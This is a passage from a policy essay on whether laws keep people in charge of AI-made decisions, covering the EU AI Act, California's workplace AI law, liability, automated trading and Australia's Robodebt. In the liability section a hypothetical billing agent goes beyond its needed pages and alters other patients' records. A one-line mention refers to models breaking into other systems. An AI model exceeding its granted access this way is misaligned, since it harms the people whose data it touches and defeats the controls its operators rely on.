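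People who can override a system may still fail to do so when it is wrong. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no limit on the share of errors that overseers may miss, and trained reviewers can miss many. The strictest requirement is for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities.

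None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that many of the technical standards companies need were still unfinished. Until December 2027, a European employer that ranks job applicants with AI has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR but not with Article 14 of the AI Act.

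California has a narrower law, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the decision using the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the decision, the employer may not use the system's output. The employer must also give the employee a written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about her.

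Corroborating a decision demands more of a reviewer than signing it, because she has to find support for it. But she may look for that support in the same data the system used. If a faulty clock recorded an employee as late 17 times, a manager who checks the attendance log will find the same false records.

If California's workplace AI law had been in force, it would probably have covered the recommendation by Luna, the AI manager in San Francisco, to dismiss an employee for lateness. It would not have covered Luna's choice of whom to hire or its failure to act for months. Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would have extended to hiring, promotion and job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

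California also reserved some professional work for people in the same session. Hospitals and clinics may not let AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports that lawyers may not fully hand over core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. These rules protect against the second degree of obsolescence more directly than most, because they concern whether professionals still make the decisions.

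### Directors and authors

Company law has long required human decision-makers, for reasons unrelated to AI. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where every director must be a "natural person", meaning a human being, so an AI system can't sit on the board. Directors can still ask an AI system for advice before every vote and follow it each time, provided they meet their duties of care and loyalty. The rule guarantees that shareholders have someone to sue, which gives directors a reason to think before they follow the advice.

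Other kinds of company are less strict. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that under some American laws on limited liability companies, a founder could write an agreement binding the company to follow a program's decisions, then withdraw and leave it with no human members. If courts accepted this, software could in practice own property, which is the step Davidson found missing from the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept it. A legislature could settle the matter with a short law requiring every company to have a human owner or manager.

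American copyright law protects a work only if it has a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture and named his AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court upheld the human-author requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026. Anyone may still make and sell pictures produced entirely by AI, but if competitors may copy them freely, a publisher has a reason to involve a person.

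The US Copyright Office generally does not consider writing a prompt enough to make someone the author of the result, but it does protect a person's creative selection and arrangement of AI-made material. In 2023 it registered the text and layout of a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not the individual images, which its creator had generated with AI. The law therefore rewards something close to creative judgement, although the reward is small if an hour of arranging satisfies the rule. The rule is also hard to enforce, because a publisher's claim that a person did the selecting is difficult to disprove.

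### What falls outside the rules

Apart from the rules on directors and authors, these laws mostly protect individuals from decisions about them, such as a refusal or a dismissal. Kulveit and colleagues worry at least as much about decisions with no identifiable victim, such as what a company invests in, which songs a platform promotes or which laws a ministry drafts. Article 22 does not ordinarily cover those decisions. A company could let AI set its strategy, have its directors approve the results and still comply with every rule described so far.

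The most prominent recent American commitment doesn't cover them either. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the process. The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company may choose a lenient evaluator.

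The accord covers serious dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that break into other systems, as happened at Hugging Face. But a model could pass every test and then decide a million benefit claims with nobody checking. The signatories say it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. That would make the commitments enforceable, but it wouldn't limit which decisions people hand over. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*, while Newsom rejected the idea that the industry could regulate itself and said that without federal leadership, states had to do more.

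### How liability changes the calculation

A rule can make it illegal or expensive to delegate judgement to AI. A company that has to pay for the harm its AI system does will stop delegating once it expects to pay more than it saves.

Suppose an insurer can decide claims with software or with staff, and staff cost $30 more per claim. A claimant who is wrongly refused loses $10,000. Staff wrongly refuse 0.5% of claims, an average harm of $50 per claim, and the software wrongly refuses 1%, an average harm of $100. Switching to software would save the insurer $30 per claim but cost claimants an average of $50 more per claim, so it would do more harm than good. The table shows what the insurer would choose under different rules.

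| Who receives compensation | Insurer's cost per claim with staff | Insurer's cost per claim with software | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $30 | $0 | software |
| 1 in 10 wrongly refused claimants | $35 | $10 | software |
| Every wrongly refused claimant | $80 | $100 | staff |
| Every wrongly refused claimant, once the software's error rate falls to 0.6% | $80 | $60 | software |
| Only claimants wrongly refused by software, at the same 0.6% | $30 | $60 | staff |

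The insurer keeps its staff only if more than 60% of wrongly refused claimants receive compensation. Most people never find out why a company refused them, so the real share could easily be much lower. If only one in ten is compensated, courts would have to award more than six times the loss for the insurer to keep its staff.

An employer that breaks California's new law owes $500 per violation. If corroborating a dismissal takes a manager two hours at $50 an hour, skipping it saves $100, so an employer saves money on average whenever the chance of a penalty is below 20%. The deterrent is probably larger than this, because public prosecutors can seek punitive damages, and once they show that an employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it complied or did not primarily rely on the system. But National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes that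 the statute does not define "primarily relies". An employer can tell its managers to record several reasons for every dismissal and argue that the software's score was only one of them.

The last two rows of the table matter more for human obsolescence. Once the software makes few enough mistakes, a rule that compensates everyone, whether staff or software made the mistake, makes delegation more attractive because staff errors now cost the insurer more. Liability discourages bad decisions, so it stops protecting the human role when AI decides better, or almost as well and more cheaply. Making the insurer pay only for the software's mistakes would keep the staff in place, but it would lead to more wrongful refusals or higher costs than necessary. Supporters of a rule that keeps people in charge of decisions AI makes well have to believe that human control is worth those extra refusals or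 costs, and say how much of either they would accept.

Liability also fails when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A start-up worth $10 million has the same amount to lose whether its agent causes $10 million of damage or $1 billion. Legislators can require insurance, as they do for drivers, but insurers struggle to price an accident that has never happened. A government may have to restrict activities that risk rare disasters in advance.

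### Who answers for an agent

A court has to decide who is responsible before anyone can be made to pay. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused him the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. Responsibility was easy to assign because one company had put the chatbot on its own website and the customer had no reason to doubt it.

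Several companies can be involved in building and using one AI agent. Suppose a clinic uses a billing agent that a start-up has built on another company's model. The agent enters a public health insurer's website, goes beyond the pages it needs and alters other patients' records. The clinic might say that it asked only for help with billing. The start-up might blame the model, which its developer had updated the week before, and the developer might blame the start-up for giving the agent too much access. If each has a one-in-three chance of having to pay for the damage, each has a third of the incentive to prevent it, although any one of them might have been able to.

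One traditional remedy is joint and several liability. The injured party can recover the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. That would protect the patients even if the start-up went bankrupt. It would also encourage the model's developer to check what its customers are doing, which some customers would resent.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so someone wrongly refused a loan by software cannot claim under it. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

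### Automated trading

Financial traders handed fast decisions to computer programs on a large scale long before language models existed, and regulators had to respond when this went wrong. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund company's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on a US share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official investigation, the company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and so made the first program sell faster as prices fell. At its lowest point that day, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and it recovered most of the sudden drop within minutes.

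An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices then steadied. A person could hardly have intervened so precisely. Nobody could have approved each trade, because the firms were trading thousands of contracts within seconds.

US regulators set automatic limits on trading and did not try to bring people back into individual trades. They introduced circuit breakers that pause trading in a single share when its price moves too far, and later price bands that block trades outside a set range. They also required brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange, for example against a limit on the total amount at risk. Brokers are responsible for these checks even when a customer's program places the order.

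These controls work only if firms operate them properly. In August 2012 a faulty software update at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent out many unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $12 million for inadequate controls. Knight had a strong commercial reason to prevent the error, because it bore the loss itself, but it still failed to do so. Circuit breakers can also cause problems. On one volatile day in August 2015 they halted trading almost 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which made those funds harder to price.

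This is still a fairly successful precedent. Markets still use automated trading, and regulators found limits that work at machine speed. It supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can keep control without approving every decision. It is less encouraging for traders, because the rules did nothing to preserve their judgement. A regulator can keep a market stable and its firms accountable even when most of the people who used to decide what to buy and sell no longer work in it.

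### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a precedent from government, and a much worse one. From 2015 to 2019, it used a simple formula, not AI, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office recorded annual income. The scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported.

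Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Her annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would record A$1,000 of unreported income for every fortnight she was on benefits and issue a demand for repayment.

Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million of it. A royal commission later heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

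The scheme was already subject to law and appeals. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before it began, that income averaging did not have a proper legal basis. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against individual debts, but the government did not challenge those rulings in a higher court, and the tribunal did not publish them. Each successful appeal helped one person while the system kept sending letters to other people. Appeals can direct human reviewers to likely errors, but relying on them is not enough unless an agency is also under some obligation to stop using an argument it repeatedly loses.

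The government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that one such debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averaging alone. It cancelled or repaid the debts and in 2020 agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation. The royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Courts, journalists and campaigners eventually stopped the scheme, so people had not lost control permanently, but it took more than four years to correct an error that anyone with an irregular income could have explained.

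Flash-crash losses were large, immediate and visible, and they fell on firms with lawyers and influence. Robodebt's losses arrived in separate letters to people who had little legal help or influence. Regulators might therefore respond quickly to an AI system that disrupts a stock exchange and slowly to one that wrongly refuses benefits, even if the second does more harm.

### Proposals for stronger limits

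Some writers want to prevent certain AI systems from existing, instead of regulating each use. One is Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes limits on systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence at levels matching or exceeding the best humans. He argues that only this combination lets AI replace people wholesale. A program that predicts how proteins fold can be excellent at that task but too narrow to run a company, and a general assistant that needs constant direction leaves a person in charge.

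He proposes four measures. Governments would require companies to account for the computing they use to train and run AI. They would also cap that computing by law and through security features built into AI chips. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would have some protection. The most dangerous systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone could build or release them.

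A few companies make the specialised chips, so Aguirre thinks governments could enforce a cap on computing through the supply chain. But a fixed cap would weaken over time, because developers learn to get the same performance from less computing. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving roughly every eight months. At that rate, matching a system just above today's cap would take 1/64 as much computing in four years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, which would affect more and more companies. Limits on a system's properties, such as its autonomy, avoid this problem, but those properties are harder to measure, since a developer can add autonomy to a general model with a few hundred lines of software.

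Aguirre's proposal would address more of the argument for obsolescence than the existing rules do, because it doesn't depend on identifying a victim or on reviewers catching mistakes. It would also require much more. He wrote it in March 2025, before general-purpose agents could do work that takes a person a week. Governments might now have to take products that many firms use every day off the market, depending on where they set the thresholds.

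Kulveit and colleagues more modestly propose measuring people's loss of influence as it happens. They would track, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions driven mainly by AI and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. A government could then tighten its rules when that share passed a certain level. But officials would have to determine which decisions count as major and whether AI mainly drove them, and companies could influence both judgments by how they describe their procedures.

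From January 2027, California will require a company that announces a mass layoff caused wholly or substantially by automation to report how many people it affects, which functions it is automating and what technology it is using. The state will publish summaries. This should produce better evidence than New York's question, which almost no company has answered by naming AI. Employers will still decide what counts as a cause, though. The notices under the No Robo Bosses Act would be closer to what Kulveit and colleagues want, since each one records a decision based primarily on software, but they go only to the employee. If employers also had to send copies to the state, the state could count them.

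Taxing the AI that employers buy would reduce their incentive to replace people. Employers pay payroll taxes on staff but not on software, so the tax system can favour software even when the two cost the same before tax. Irwin and colleagues say their token tax descends from "robot taxes" meant to remove this advantage. But they would tax only final consumption, not AI that one business sells to another. A student who pays for a chatbot would bear the tax, while a bank that buys AI to replace its loan officers would not. The tax could raise money to support people who lose their jobs, but as designed it would do little to discourage businesses from replacing them.

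Extending it to businesses would fix that, but it would also discourage useful investment and make enforcement harder. Irwin and colleagues want the companies that rent out computing to count the tokens, partly because AI developers can misreport them. A bank that runs a model on its own machines has no such company to count its tokens, which they list as an unsolved problem. Token counts also vary with the language, so a flat tax per token would charge speakers of some languages more for the same sentence. They propose different rates for different models to deal with this.

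### Arguments against regulating, and replies

A common objection to these proposals is that if AI reads scans or decides claims better than people do, each month of delay leads to avoidable deaths or wasted money. A rule written for a weak system can also stay in force after the system improves. If Swedish law had required two radiologists to read every scan, the screening programme could not have cut their reading by 44%. Supporters can answer this by writing rules that let an agency reduce human review once it has shown that the results are at least as good. This works better for scans, where researchers can count the cancers found, than for sentencing or foreign policy, where people disagree about what a good result is.

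Legislators may also not yet know enough to regulate AI well. When Newsom vetoed the 2025 bill, he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using even harmless tools, and said the state should first see how its forthcoming privacy regulations worked (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The narrower law he signed a year later suggests that waiting can improve a rule. But the technology writer David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects, and hardest once people depend on it. An agency that has dismissed the staff who could decide cases without AI will find it expensive to obey a later law that requires such staff.

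Rivalry between states is a more difficult objection. If one country limits AI in its companies and its army, another may gain an economic or military advantage. Aguirre accepts that lasting limits need international agreements and compares them to controls on nuclear weapons. Inspectors can look for reactors and enrichment plants, and large data centres are similarly hard to hide, but it would be much harder to tell whether a general still makes his own decisions. Rules on domestic matters such as dismissals or benefit claims face less of this objection, because having a person review those decisions does little to weaken a country's military.

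Regulation can also favour the large firms whose power worries its supporters. Google can easily afford a compliance department that costs $2 million a year, but the same expense could ruin a start-up. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half, according to a study by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022). Removing some of those apps was probably justified, but the fall in new ones suggests that the law made it harder to compete. The EU has tried to limit this effect in the AI Act, with simpler paperwork and lower penalties for smaller companies. Rules based on possible harm or the amount of computing would put most of the burden on the biggest developers, although a small company can also build a dangerous agent on somebody else's model.

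The state is not a neutral regulator either. Aguirre's chip controls would let governments decide who may use powerful AI, and a government could abuse that power to keep the best systems for itself, as Duvenaud fears. Existing laws already treat some state activities more leniently. The AI Act does not cover military systems, and the two-person check on biometric matches has an exception for police. California's law does bind public employers, so a legislature can include the state if it wants to. Robodebt is a strong argument for doing so, because the government itself delegated the decisions and the people it harmed could not switch to another provider.

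Supporters of markets and liability think that both respond faster than legislators and don't require anyone to predict which uses will be harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor agree in part, since they expect the consequences of errors to be the main check on harmful uses. Opponents of California's law worried about the burden on employers. For example, the California Farm Bureau's *Automated Decision-Making System, Tech Displacement Notification Bills Clear Senate* (2026) records the bureau's opposition to a bill that would add compliance duties and potential legal liability.

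This approach seems adequate for visible accidents with identifiable victims and defendants who can pay. It depends heavily on victims finding out that they were harmed, as the insurance example shows, and on courts deciding who is responsible for an agent. It also doesn't help anyone who thinks people should keep certain decisions even when AI would make them well, because nobody can sue over a profession's loss of authority or a board that no longer has ideas of its own.

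Rules that reserve decisions for people address that loss, but they last only as long as legislators support them. If the companies that profit from delegation gain influence and workers lose it, as Kulveit and colleagues predict, the companies can lobby to repeal the rules or weaken them until they have little effect. In the EU, companies and governments have already secured a 16-month delay to Article 14, which has not yet applied to anyone. The official reason, that standards were unfinished, is credible, and the delay does not repeal the article. Voters would still find it easier to defend an existing law that keeps people involved in decisions than to win a new one after losing their economic bargaining power.
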